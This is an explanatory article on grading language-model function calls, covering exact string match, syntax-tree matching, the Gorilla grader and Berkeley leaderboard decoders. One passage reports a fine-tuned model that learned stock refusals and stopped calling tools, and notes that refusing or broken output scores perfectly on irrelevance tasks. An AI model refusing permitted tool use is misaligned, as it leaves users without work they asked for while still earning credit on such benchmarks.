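# Grading function calls by structured comparison instead of exact string match

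## What a function call is and why comparing text misgrades it

Function calling, also known as tool calling, connects a large language model to other software. On its own, a language model only produces text, so it cannot look up tomorrow's weather or refund an order. But a developer can give the model a description of a function in another program, and the model can then write a function call, which is a request to run that function with particular inputs. The developer's program reads the call, runs the function and returns the result to the model. AI agents, which are systems that work through a task over many steps, act mainly through function calls.

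Researchers use benchmarks, which are collections of test tasks, to measure how well models write function calls. Each task gives the model a user's request and some functions to choose from, and a program called the grader decides whether the model's call is right. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, introduced what became the standard benchmark in the field. It says no standard had existed before because realistic functions were hard to collect and it was hard to tell when a call is valid.

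### From tool schema to function call

Suppose a weather function called `get_weather` requires a city and a number of days to forecast. It also accepts an optional temperature unit, which defaults to Fahrenheit. The developer writes all this down in a tool schema, usually in JSON, a plain-text notation for data. The schema contains the function's name, a description, and its parameters (the named inputs), with their types and a list of the required ones.

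```
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the weather forecast for a city",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "days": {"type": "integer"},
      "unit": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
               "description": "Default is fahrenheit"}
    },
    "required": ["city", "days"]
  }
}
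```

According to OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *Define tools*, both companies insert the developer's schemas as text into the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before the user's message. If the user asks for the weather in New York over the next 3 days, the model can return the name `get_weather` and the arguments `{"city": "New York", "days": 3}`. The application runs the function and sends the forecast back to the model, which then answers the user. One response can contain no call, one call or several.

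Small choices in the schema change which calls are correct. Anthropic's guide has its own `get_weather` function with an optional unit, and its sample call leaves the unit out. OpenAI's guide defines nearly the same function but requires the unit, so leaving it out would be an error there. OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which guarantees that calls fit the schema but requires the developer to list every parameter as required and mark optional ones by allowing null. The model then writes null where it would otherwise have left the parameter out.

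### Six outputs, one of them wrong

Each task in a benchmark has a reference call, which is the call or set of calls considered correct. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of part of the Berkeley leaderboard to another evaluation framework, includes a task in which the user describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has a function for binomial probabilities, and the reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. This call is a line of Python code instead of JSON, and a benchmark can ask the model to write its calls the same way.

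In that style, the reference call for the New York question could be `get_weather(city="New York", days=3, unit="fahrenheit")`. The simplest grader is exact string match, which passes an output only if its text is identical to the reference text. The table compares it with two looser rules on six outputs. One rule passes anything within six single-character changes of the reference. The other parses the call, splitting it into function name, argument names and values, and passes it only if all of these match the reference. We assume for now that the weather service treats "NYC" and "New York" as the same place.

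| Output | What differs | Correct? | Exact string match | Within six characters | Parsed, then compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_weather(unit="fahrenheit", city="New York", days=3)` | argument order | yes | fail | fail | pass |
| `get_weather(city='New York', days=3, unit='fahrenheit')` | quotation marks | yes | fail | pass | pass |
| `get_weather(city = "New York", days = 3, unit = "fahrenheit")` | spacing | yes | fail | pass | pass |
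| `get_weather(city="New York", days=3)` | default left out | yes | fail | fail | fail |
| `get_weather(city="NYC", days=3, unit="fahrenheit")` | name of the city | yes | fail | pass | fail |
| `get_weather(city="New York", days=8, unit="fahrenheit")` | one digit | no | fail | pass | fail |

Exact string match fails all six outputs, but only the last one is wrong. The other five are false failures, which are correct outputs that the grader marks wrong. Exact string match produces no false passes here, which would be wrong outputs marked correct, and it almost never will as long as the reference call is right. Its errors therefore make models look worse than they are.

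The size of the error from comparing text depends on the task. *Less Is More* (2026) reports figures for a related task, writing queries that search the structure of a program's source code. When Qwen 72B wrote these queries directly, 26.7% matched the reference text exactly, while 43.3% returned the same results as the reference query. Text comparison therefore rejected more than a third of the queries that produced the right result. The gap was smaller when the model filled in a JSON form and fixed code turned the form into a query, because that code writes each query in only one way. These figures are a rough guide for function calls, because the task is different and two different queries can return the same results by luck.

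### Loosening the rule

Allowing small differences in the text doesn't fix the grading. Under the six-character rule, three of the five correct outputs now pass, but so does the incorrect request for eight days. That request is the closest output to the reference. It differs by one character, while changing the quotation marks alters four and leaving out the unit removes nineteen. Any cutoff loose enough to pass a correct output would therefore pass the incorrect one too.

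Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, needed to label a large number of function calls as right or wrong. They tried BLEU, a standard score for how much two texts overlap, but dropped it because calls that would do the wrong thing sometimes scored high and correct calls with cosmetic differences sometimes scored low. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to buy 150 shares, and a call with the amount 1500 differs from the correct one by a single character.

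Parsing works better because it removes only differences that have no meaning. *RFC 8259* (Bray), the internet standard for JSON, defines a JSON object as an unordered collection of names and values, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax* allows extra spaces between elements but counts spaces inside a string, so "New York" and "NewYork" stay different. Python treats single and double quotation marks the same. A parser for code typically produces an abstract syntax tree (AST), which, as *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains, leaves out punctuation and whitespace and keeps the logical parts. Structured comparison of calls is usually called "AST matching" after this tree. In the weather example, it removes three false failures and still catches the wrong digit.

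The call without a unit and the call with "NYC" still fail, and better parsing will not change that, because their contents differ from the reference. To accept them, the grader needs information about the tool.

A grader that ignores missing optional arguments would accept the call without a unit, but it would also accept that call if the user had asked for Celsius, even though the call would return Fahrenheit. Agarwal and colleagues' checker accepts an omitted argument only if the schema documents a default and that default equals the reference value. This avoids the false pass, but it only works where the developer documented the default.

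City names raise a similar problem. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that compares calls, with "NYC" and "New York" as an example of equivalent values. That is reasonable for a weather service that understands abbreviations, but if the service looks up full city names in a table, "NYC" would produce an error and the call would be wrong. A general rule accepting abbreviations would also pass some wrong calls, since "LA" can mean Los Angeles or Louisiana. The Berkeley leaderboard instead uses a list of accepted values that its authors write for each argument.

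Many papers call a false failure a "false negative" and a false pass a "false positive", but they define these terms differently. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of four tool-calling benchmarks, a false negative is a run that the benchmark failed but a human reviewer judged successful. Agarwal and colleagues count a false negative when their own checker accepts a call that the Berkeley checker rejects, but this disagreement does not by itself prove either checker right. In *PluginEval* (2026), by Xu, Julius and colleagues, a false negative is mostly a mistake by the model, which left out a call or got an argument wrong when the request needed a tool. A high false-negative rate would therefore indicate a problem with the benchmark in the first paper, but with the model in the last.

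### The decisions inside a grader

Designing a grader that goes beyond exact string match requires several separate choices, and two graders both called "AST matching" can differ in those choices.

The benchmark's software has to find the call before it can compare anything. This is easy when the provider's interface returns the call as a separate block of JSON. When the model writes the call as ordinary text, perhaps with an explanation around it, the software has to extract the call, and if that fails, a correct call counts as wrong.

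The grader also needs a rule for which names and arguments must be present. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, restates the Berkeley leaderboard's rules as a prompt for a judging model, which requires the function name and argument names to match exactly, including upper and lower case. Requiring an exact function name is easy to justify, because a program cannot run a function under a name that does not exist. It is less clear which arguments to require, since the model may omit a unit that the reference includes, or include `unit="fahrenheit"` when the reference omits it.

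Deciding which values count as equal leaves the most room for judgement, for numbers as well as words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a judging model that accepts differences in case and a reworded search phrase. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark built from conversations, scores text values by how closely they agree with the reference. It marks all other values, such as numbers, as either matching or not, which would catch the forecast for eight days.

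Named arguments can appear in any order within a call, but the order of items in a list may matter. Swapping two stops on a delivery route changes the route, while swapping two search keywords usually changes nothing, and both look the same in JSON. The order of the calls themselves matters when one depends on another. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a user wants the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland, and the agent can make the three calls in any order because they are independent. But an agent that has to move to a folder and then open a file there cannot swap the two steps. For a dataset full of such sequences, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of their checker that compares the calls in order.

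Finally, the grader has to combine several calls into one score. The usual rule is all or nothing, so one wrong call out of three fails the whole task. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, reasoning that an agent that gets most of the way is better than one that fails immediately. All-or-nothing rules differ in how they treat extra calls. The prompt in *UniACE* requires the number of calls to match exactly. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* only requires every expected call to have a match, so it doesn't penalize extra calls. That rule ignores a harmless extra weather lookup, but it would also pass an agent that orders 150 shares twice.

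### Four families of grader

Text match compares the output with the reference as strings, either exactly or by degree of similarity. Structured comparison parses both calls and compares their parts without running anything, which let Patil and colleagues cover thousands of functions. State comparison runs the calls in a simulated system and checks the resulting state. In Anthropic's example of an agent that books flights, that means checking whether the reservation exists in the database. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the output, usually alongside the reference, and decides whether it is correct.

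Other kinds of grader also trade false failures against false passes. A weather lookup changes nothing in the system, so a grader that compared only final states would pass the request for eight days along with the other five outputs. An LLM judge can recognise "NYC" without a list of accepted names, but it may overlook the wrong number of days. Agarwal and colleagues tried a strong model as a judge and rejected it, partly because it often passed calls with a subtly wrong value.

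## Gorilla (2023): finding a call inside generated code

*Gorilla* (2023), by Patil, Zhang and colleagues, contains an early example of structured comparison. They trained a language model, also called Gorilla, to write calls to machine-learning libraries, and built a benchmark, APIBench, to test it. The models they compared it with are long out of date, but the grader, which compares syntax trees, is still of interest. The same group later built the Berkeley leaderboard, where they again compare syntax trees.

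Every call in APIBench loads a ready-made machine-learning model, such as an image classifier, from a hub, a website where people publish them. The benchmark's database has 1,645 entries, one per hub model: 94 from Torch Hub, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 925 from Hugging Face. Each entry records the hub model's domain, a task category such as "Object Detection", and the call that loads the model. GPT-4 wrote ten user requests for each entry and was instructed not to reveal the hub model's name.

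### Why text match and unit tests fit badly

In one request, an engineer at Uber wants to recognise pedestrians and cars in an image. The first line below is the call in the database entry, and the second is the dataset's answer.

```
torch.hub.load(repo_or_dir='datvuthanh/hybridnets', model='hybridnets', pretrained=True)

model = torch.hub.load('datvuthanh/hybridnets', 'hybridnets', pretrained=True)
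```

Both lines load the same hub model, HybridNets. The second leaves out two argument names, which Python allows, and stores the result in a variable. Exact string match against the database would mark the dataset's own answer wrong. A language model's outputs vary even more, because they may also include import lines or code that uses the result.

Many requests also have several right answers. Patil and colleagues count more than 40 hub models that can classify an image, and the DenseNet family alone has four configurations. Cleaning up the text would not make a call to one of these models match a call to another.

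The usual way to grade generated code is with unit tests, which run the code and check what it returns. But any image classifier returns a label, so a test cannot easily show whether the language model picked a suitable classifier. Running the code also takes substantial resources. In the 2024 conference version of *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues write that a single Hugging Face call can need the right libraries, matching versions of the graphics software, and hardware such as a GPU with 40 GB of memory. They considered it impractical to run every output in an academic setting.

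### From generated code to a verdict

The grader first works out which database entry the code is calling, and then checks whether that entry is the right kind. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.benchmarks.apibench*, a modified port of the original evaluation script, shows the steps:

1. The prompt asks for an answer in labelled fields, and the script cuts out the text between the labels `api_call` and `api_provider`.
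2. It parses this text into a syntax tree and lists the subtrees. A subtree is one node of the tree with everything below it, so the assignment to `model` is one subtree and the call inside it is another.
3. It goes through the database in order. For each entry, it looks for a subtree that calls the entry's function, such as `torch.hub.load`.
4. It checks that the entry's important arguments appear in that subtree. The first entry to pass is the match.
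5. It compares the domain of the matched entry with the domain of the reference entry. If they are the same, the answer is correct.

Listing subtrees lets the script find the call wherever it appears among the extra code. Step 4 ignores optional arguments. For Torch Hub, the script checks `repo_or_dir` and `model`, the two arguments that PyTorch's documentation lists as required for `torch.hub.load`. For TensorFlow Hub, it checks only the address of the hub model.

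Because the script ignores the rest, it accepts `pretrained=False` in place of `pretrained=True`. For DenseNet, this loads a network with random weights, which is useless as a classifier.

### Hallucinations and wrong calls

Patil and colleagues divide failures into two types. A call that matches no entry in the database is a hallucination, which they describe as "invoking an entirely imagined tool". A call that matches an entry from the wrong domain is an error. The accuracy, hallucination and error rates add up to 100%.

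The distinction is useful because a developer would fix the two problems differently. But the grader checks only whether the database contains a tool, not whether the tool exists. Hugging Face hosted about 203,681 models at the time and the database has 925 of them, so nearly every real Hugging Face model would count as imaginary. TensorFlow Hub had 801 models in its latest version, and Gorilla excluded 175 of them for poor documentation, so only the Torch Hub list is complete.

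In one of the Gorilla paper's figures, Claude answers a Torch Hub request with a call to torchaudio, a different library. The figure labels this an incorrect call, but under the paper's written definition it would be a hallucination, because a database of Torch Hub calls has nothing from torchaudio to match.

The table gives the main results for models that saw the request but no documentation. Each cell shows accuracy, then the hallucination rate.

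| Model | Torch Hub | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 59% / 7% | 72% / 11% | 84% / 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% / 19% | 17% / 36% | 42% / 48% |
| GPT-4 | 39% / 37% | 20% / 37% | 18% / 79% |
| Claude | 19% / 66% | 6% / 78% | 9% / 88% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0% / 100% | 0% / 98% | 0% / 100% |

Gorilla, a version of LLaMA-7B trained on this dataset, leads in every column, but the Hugging Face column uses two graders. Because the database is so incomplete there, the researchers applied the full procedure only to Gorilla and checked only whether the other models' answers named the right domain. The 52-point gap between Gorilla and GPT-4 in that column is therefore not a like-for-like comparison.

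The high hallucination rates probably also reflect how the models wrote their answers. In the conference version, Patil and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-4's accuracy on TensorFlow Hub rose from 18% to 77% while its hallucination rate fell from 79% to 12%. The examples can show a model what an answer should look like, but three cannot teach it the addresses of 626 hub models. Formatting would also help explain why, when the prompt included the correct documentation, the grader still counted 38% of GPT-4's TensorFlow Hub calls as hallucinations, against 0.3% of GPT-3.5's.

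The reported scores are inconsistent. The main table lists Gorilla without examples at 59% on Torch Hub and 72% on Hugging Face, but the table for the three-example experiment lists it at 76% and 58%. The paper does not explain the difference. The same table gives GPT-3.5 with three examples 73% accuracy and 73% hallucination on Torch Hub, which is impossible if the outcomes add up to 100%.

### What the substring test lets through

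In step 4, the script takes the entry's value, strips the single quotation marks and looks for that string anywhere in the text of the call, instead of comparing it with the corresponding argument.

Looser comparison sometimes helps. In the paper's illustration of the method, the language model's call names the repository `pytorch/vision:v0.10.0`, while the database lists `pytorch/vision`. The suffix only selects a version, so the call is fine, but a strict comparison would have wrongly failed it.

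But consider this answer to the request about pedestrians and cars:

```
torch.hub.load('datvuthanh/hybridnets', 'pedestrian_detector', pretrained=True)
```

The repository is real, but it offers no model called `pedestrian_detector`, so the call would crash. The script finds `datvuthanh/hybridnets`, then finds `hybridnets` inside the repository name, so the call would match the HybridNets entry with any second argument. The domain is also right, so the answer wrongly passes, although the hallucination measure is meant to catch this kind of invented name.

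The test also ignores position, so a call with the two arguments swapped would pass. It can identify the wrong hub model too. The name of `resnet50`, an image classifier, is part of the name of `fcn_resnet50`, which divides an image into regions. If a database listed the classifier first, the script would mistake a correct call to `fcn_resnet50` for a call to the classifier and mark it wrong.

Comparing each argument separately would fix all of this. The script already builds a syntax tree to find the call, and the tree holds the arguments as separate nodes, but the script then searches text instead of using those nodes.

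At least in CAMEL-AI's port, a call to the wrong function can pass. If no subtree calls the right function, the loop ends on the last subtree it checked, and the script tests the arguments there. A call to an invented function such as `load_detector` would pass if it had the right TensorFlow Hub address as an argument.

### Credit by domain

Once the script has identified an entry, it checks only the entry's domain. The grader can therefore handle requests that have 40 right answers without a list of them, but it also accepts any entry from the correct domain when the request has other requirements.

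Patil and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an image classifier with at least 80% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of test images. ResNeXt-101 32x16d, a Torch Hub classifier with 84.2% accuracy, would be a correct choice, but MobileNetV2 would not, because its accuracy is only 71.88%. The domain rule passes both because both are classifiers.

Gorilla (2023) reports such cases separately, for the Torch Hub models with a documented accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored 74% under the domain rule but respected the accuracy requirement only 44% of the time. The Gorilla model scored 72% and 48%. On requests like these, the domain rule therefore overstates by 24 to 30 points how often the call does what the user asked.

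The rule's strictness depends on how finely Gorilla divides each hub into domains. Torch Hub has six domains for its 94 models, so a lucky match is fairly easy. TensorFlow Hub has 57 domains, some of which overlap, such as "image-classification", "image-classifier" and "image-classification-logits". A good classifier from one of these would fail a request whose reference is in another.

### Errors in the software around the grader

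How the script extracts the call can also cause false failures. In the port, it finds the colon after the `api_call` label and skips two characters, assuming a space follows the colon. If the language model leaves out the space, the script cuts off the first letter of the call, so `hub.load` becomes `ub.load`, which matches nothing.

The port has a more serious bug in how it handles hallucinations. When a call matches no entry, the search returns −1. The script marks a hallucination but then continues to the domain comparison, where Python treats the index −1 as the last item in the list. The call passes if the last database entry has the right domain, and otherwise the script records an ordinary error, so the port never reports a hallucination. The Gorilla paper reports hallucination rates of up to 100%, so its scores cannot have come from this code, and a team that ran APIBench through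 the port would get different results for the same outputs.

### The check against human judgement

For the conference version, Patil and colleagues checked 100 random Gorilla outputs by hand. The metric matched the human evaluation on all 100, with 78 marked correct and 22 incorrect.

Perfect agreement on 100 outputs suggests that the two disagree on fewer than about 3% of Gorilla's outputs overall. The evidence on false failures is weaker because only 22 outputs failed. At the 95% confidence level, as many as one in eight of the metric's rejections could be false without any showing up in a sample of this size.

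A bigger limitation is that every output came from Gorilla. It was trained on calls from this dataset in this answer format, so it was unlikely to leave out a space or write a call in an unfamiliar way. GPT-4, Claude and the other models it was compared with were the most likely to do so, but the human evaluation included none of their outputs. The evaluation also asked only whether Gorilla called "the right API". If the reviewers accepted any hub model that suited the task, as the domain rule does, their agreement is not evidence about requests with extra requirements.

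Gorilla (2023) also reports the results of running the code, and 72 of the 100 outputs worked. The paper attributes the 6-point gap to problems outside the call. In one example, Gorilla loads the right sentiment classifier, but a later line tries to loop over a single number and crashes. A grader that ran the whole program would have failed that output even though the call was correct. That would be a false failure in a test of only whether the model can choose and write a call, although a user who asked for a working program would still have had to fix the code.

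## How the Berkeley leaderboard turns model output into a call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) was online by 13 March 2024, when Willison (2024) noted that the developers' own model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. In August 2024, Gorilla (2024), the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, released version 2, which added requests from real users. Version 3 added multi-turn conversations in September. In July 2025, Gorilla announced version 4, which added web search, memory and a test of format sensitivity. Patil and colleagues presented the accompanying paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the same month.

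In version 4, the agentic tasks (web search and memory) make up 40% of the total score and the multi-turn tasks 30%. The remaining 30% comes from single-turn tasks, split equally among "non-live" tasks curated by experts, "live" tasks contributed by users, and "irrelevance" tasks, where the model should not call any function. The format test does not count towards the total.

The table shows the single-turn categories, with task counts from EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of an evaluation framework that can run the benchmark.

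| Category | What the model should write | Curated tasks | User-contributed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one call | 550 | 258 |
| Multiple | one call, chosen from several functions | 200 | 1,053 |
| Parallel | several calls | 200 | 16 |
| Parallel multiple | several calls, chosen from several functions | 200 | 24 |
| Irrelevance | no call | 240 | 884 |
| Relevance | any call | none | 16 |

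Of the 550 curated simple tasks, 400 use Python, 100 Java and 50 JavaScript.

Before the grader can compare a call with the reference, the harness (the software that runs the benchmark) has to find the function name and arguments in the model's output. In native mode, a tool-calling interface returns them in a separate field. In prompt mode, the model writes its call as ordinary text, usually a line of Python, so the result depends much more on the benchmark's decoder.

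### Decoding one output

Llama Stack, an open-source framework from Meta, contains a port of the version 3 decoder. The official software has since moved to version 4, so its details may differ. Suppose the weather function is now called `weather.get_forecast` and the model writes:

```
weather.get_forecast(city="New York",
                     days=3)
```

The port processes this output in five steps:

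1. It deletes the line breaks.
2. It adds a square bracket at either end if one is missing, so that the output looks like a list of calls.
3. It strips the brackets off again and parses the rest as a Python expression. The brackets from step 2 matter only for Java and JavaScript, where the port always cuts off the first and last characters.
4. It rebuilds the function name. In the syntax tree, `get_forecast` is an attribute of `weather`, so the port collects the two parts separately and joins them with a dot.
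5. It reads the name of each argument and converts the value into an ordinary Python value.

The result is `[{"weather.get_forecast": {"city": "New York", "days": 3}}]`, which the grader then compares with its accepted values.

The whole output has to be valid Python, so decoding fails if the model opens with a phrase such as "Here is the call:". It also fails if the model puts a single space before its opening bracket. Because the text then doesn't start with a bracket, the port adds one in front of the space. Step 3 strips the added bracket but stops at the space, which leaves the model's opening bracket unmatched.

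Decoding changes other outputs without raising an error. The table again uses the `get_weather` function, which requires a city and a number of days.

| Output | Valid call in Python? | What the port reads |
|---|---|---|
| `get_weather("New York", 3)` | yes | no arguments |
| `get_weather({"city": "New York", "days": 3})` | no | both arguments, with the right values |
| `get_weather(city="New York", days=3, unit=fahrenheit)` | no | all three arguments, with `unit` as text |
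| `get_weather(city="New York", days=2+1)` | yes | `days` is 3 |
| `get_weather(city="New York", days=+3)` | yes | `days` is −3 |

The first row is probably the most important, because programmers often leave out argument names. The port keeps an unnamed argument only if it is a dictionary, so it discards "New York" and 3, and the call fails for missing parameters. One reason to require names is that JSON objects are unordered, so the tool schema does not strictly define which parameter comes first. But if the real function takes the city first, the port wrongly fails the call, and the error message is misleading because the model did supply both values.

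In the second and third rows, the port accepts calls that Python would reject. Python would pass the whole dictionary as the city and then raise an error because the number of days is missing. It would also reject `fahrenheit` without quotation marks unless the program had defined a variable with that name. These are false passes if the benchmark is meant to test working Python, but they are reasonable if the Python is only a notation for the model's choice of function and values.

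The last row shows a bug in the port, which treats every sign in front of a number as a minus sign. The port also evaluates sums such as `2+1` by running them as code. Since a sum can contain a function call, a model's output could run arbitrary code on the grading machine.

Line breaks can cause parsing errors when a task needs several calls. Two calls on separate lines are valid Python, but step 1 joins them with nothing in between, so the parser rejects both. The same two calls decode correctly with a comma between them.

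### Broken calls that count as refusals

In one irrelevance task in EvalScope's documentation, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres. The only available function computes body mass index from weight and height, so the model should not call it.

Llama Stack's port passes an irrelevance task if decoding fails or produces an empty list. This works for a normal refusal, because an English sentence is almost never valid Python. But suppose the model writes:

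```
determine_body_mass_index(weight=10 kg, height=5 m)
```

The model chose a useless function and passed it the triangle's measurements, with units. The units make the line invalid Python, so decoding fails and the port counts the answer as a correct refusal. Without the units, the call would decode and the model would fail the task, so the additional mistake raises its score.

A model that never produces a readable call gets a perfect score on the irrelevance tasks. *ToLeaP* (2025), an evaluation of open models, reports that Llama-3.2-1B scores 0% in every category that requires a call and 100% in both irrelevance categories. Gemma-2-2b-it and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B have the same scores. Under the version 4 weights, a model with these scores would earn 10 points out of 100.

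The relevance category tests for the opposite problem, but it has only 16 tasks, compared with 1,124 irrelevance tasks. It is also very lenient, since the port passes any output that decodes to a call, even if the function or arguments are wrong.

A model that refuses too often also has an advantage on irrelevance tasks, even if it has become worse at calling tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuned a small model on public tool-use data that included many stock refusals. The model learned from these not to call tools, and its accuracy on the non-live tasks fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. When they filtered out the refusals, non-live accuracy recovered to 84.8%. An irrelevance score should therefore be read alongside the scores on tasks that do need a call, and ideally the failed outputs too.

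### Native mode and prompt mode

The same model can appear on the leaderboard twice. The suffix "-FC", as in `gpt-4o-2024-11-20-FC`, means that the model runs in native mode, according to Gorilla's official package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

Native mode avoids most of the problems above because the arguments arrive as JSON with their names attached, so there are no unnamed arguments to lose and no surrounding text to remove. Even so, GPT-4-1106-Preview scored lower in native mode in 2024, with an overall accuracy of 79.65% compared with 85.65% in prompt mode. A user asked about the gap in *Why Does Function Calling Lower Model Accuracy on Berkeley Leaderboard?*, a discussion thread in the project's code repository. The reply suggested that some native interfaces did not support several calls at once, so models scored zero on those tasks in native mode, whereas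 a prompt could ask for a list of calls. This explanation is plausible in general, but the reply gave no breakdown for GPT-4.

More recent evidence from outside BFCL's own prompt mode also favours calls written as code. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave 14 models the BFCL version 4 tools as Python functions and ran the scripts the models wrote. Eleven of the 14 scored at least as high as with native JSON calls, and the GPT-5.6 family improved by 10.6%. Some of the gain may come not from the notation but from the script's ability to pass the result of one call to the next without returning to the model.

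Native mode also causes mismatches in function names, because many BFCL names contain a dot, such as `math.gcd`, and some providers do not allow dots. The harness then has to offer the function as `math_gcd`, so a correct call has a different name from the reference. EvalScope's `underscore_to_dot` setting, which is on by default, reconciles the two spellings before grading. With the wrong setting, every correct call to a renamed function would be marked wrong.

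### Choosing a parser for an open model

OpenAI and Anthropic convert their models' raw text into structured calls on their own servers. For an open model, the person running the benchmark has to set up this conversion. Their server needs a chat template, which turns the conversation and the tool schemas into the text the model reads, and a parser, which finds the calls in the text the model writes. Model families write calls in different formats, so each needs a parser that handles its format.

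According to NVIDIA's *Tool-calling*, a guide to running BFCL version 3, the harness can either parse model output with BFCL's own code, which covers the models the benchmark supports, or leave parsing to the server. NVIDIA has to supply a separate parsing script for one of its own models, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5.

Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, had to choose a parser for each of the 15 open models they tested. They used Hermes for EngGPT2 and Qwen3, and others for Llama, Mistral's model and gpt-oss. The parser they chose for Google's Gemma models could not read the output properly. Velvet-14B's developers had reportedly trained it to call tools, but Sassella and colleagues could not find out what format it used, and the two parsers that seemed most plausible did not work.

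The Berkeley leaderboard ran models without a native mode in prompt mode. For models that supported both, it tried both modes and reported the better result. Reporting the better result protects a model from a bad parser, but it gives models that support both modes two attempts and the others only one.

Sassella and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their claim that native tool calling is "decisive for success on the BFCL benchmark". Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct, which they ran only in prompt mode, scored higher on BFCL than EngGPT2, which has a native mode. Gemma-3-12b also scored higher than EngGPT2, even though its native parser did not work properly.

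Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured how much the wrong parser can lower a model's score. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 100 simple Python tasks and graded it with the official scorer, from the same code version as the March 2026 package. The model scored 0% with the Hermes parser, which the guidance for the wider Qwen2.5 family recommends, and 96% with a template and parser made for Qwen2.5-Coder. The weights, tasks and scorer were the same in both runs.

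The model had written calls, but it put the JSON in a code block, and the Hermes parser accepts a call only between particular tags. Wang and Sang wrote a simple extractor that looked for JSON calls without access to the reference answers. It recovered 97 calls from the 100 original outputs, and 92 of them passed the official checker. If the test is meant to measure which function and arguments the model chose, at least 92 of the 100 failures were false.

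Fixing this required replacing both the template and the parser. Wang and Sang tried each combination of the two templates and the two parsers on 200 tasks, half of them multi-turn. The server found a call in the first response for 196 tasks when they replaced both parts, and for none when they replaced only one. The dedicated parser looks for a different tag, and the model writes that tag only when the dedicated template shows it how.

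A mismatch like this can also hide differences between models. In a separate coding test with a single tool, Wang and Sang ran five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with the Hermes parser. The server reported no calls from any of them, but outputs containing something like a call rose from 0 in 100 for the smallest model to 80 in 100 for the largest. A benchmark that counted only parsed calls would have shown no improvement with size.

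None of these runs produced an error message. The server returned a normal response with an empty list of calls, as it would if the model had made no tool call. The same setup would have given the model a perfect score on BFCL's irrelevance tasks.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents on longer tasks, describes a failure that is harder to notice than an all-or-nothing one like this. One model usually wrote its calls in a format the server recognised, and 202 of its 277 replies parsed normally. But 64 runs ended because the server found no call in the last reply, and in 60 of them that reply was a call, often incomplete, in a format the server did not parse. Because the model's score was low but not zero, it could easily have been mistaken for a weak agent.

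Wang and Sang recommend a check before each evaluation. Their 98-line script sends the server a request that should produce a known call and verifies that the right name and arguments come back. This would catch a complete mismatch, but a single request could easily miss a model that only sometimes changes format.

Another option is constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing output that does not fit the schema. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), this guarantees that the output parses, but the call can still name the wrong function or contain the wrong values. The constraint can also change what the model does, so scores with and without it are not directly comparable. In Wang and Sang's coding test, Llama-3.1-8B called the wrong tool on 22 of 100 tasks. Turning on strict mode reduced this to zero and raised the number of solved tasks from 44 to 61.

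### How much the required format changes a score

Even when the harness finds the call, it may reject the way the model labels the parts. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, studied this on 300 BFCL tasks with their own JSON scorer, which requires the keys `name` and `arguments`. It marks an answer wrong if the model picks the right function and values but writes `function_name` and `parameters`.

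They then graded the same outputs again, treating such keys as equivalent. For Qwen3-4B, adding instructions that specified the expected keys raised the score by 20.3 points under the strict rule but lowered it by 9.0 points under the lenient one. The instructions had led the model to use the expected keys but had made its calls worse in other ways.

These figures also imply that the keys alone must have caused false failures in at least 29% of the model's original answers. The lenient rule never fails an answer that the strict rule passes, so the two changes could not otherwise differ by 29.3 points. The official leaderboard's usual prompt mode avoids this problem because a Python call has no such keys, but researchers who adapt BFCL to JSON can easily introduce it.

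BFCL version 4 tests format sensitivity as a separate category but leaves the result out of the total score, so a model that does well only in the usual format is not ranked lower for it. *Notation Matters* (2026) adapted the benchmark's prompt mode to other notations, so that models both read the tool schemas and wrote their calls in the new format. On multi-turn tasks it could change only the input notation, because the multi-turn grader accepts calls only in Python.

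## How the Berkeley leaderboard compares a call with its accepted values

Decoding produces a function name and a set of named arguments. The Berkeley checker compares them with a reference that gives one function name and, for each argument, an accepted-value set, which lists the values that count as correct. The rules described here, like the decoding steps, come from Llama Stack's port of version 3. The example calls are derived from the port's code to show what it would do, and none is a benchmark task.

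### A reference entry

For the New York forecast over the next 3 days, the benchmark's authors could write this entry:

```
{"get_weather": {
    "city": ["New York", "New York City", "NYC"],
    "days": [3],
    "unit": ["fahrenheit", ""]
}}
```

The leaderboard lists a set of accepted values for each argument because a request rarely specifies an exact value for every argument. A user who mentions New York has not chosen between "New York" and "NYC", and may not have thought about the unit. If each argument had only one reference value, a model would have to guess the expected spelling.

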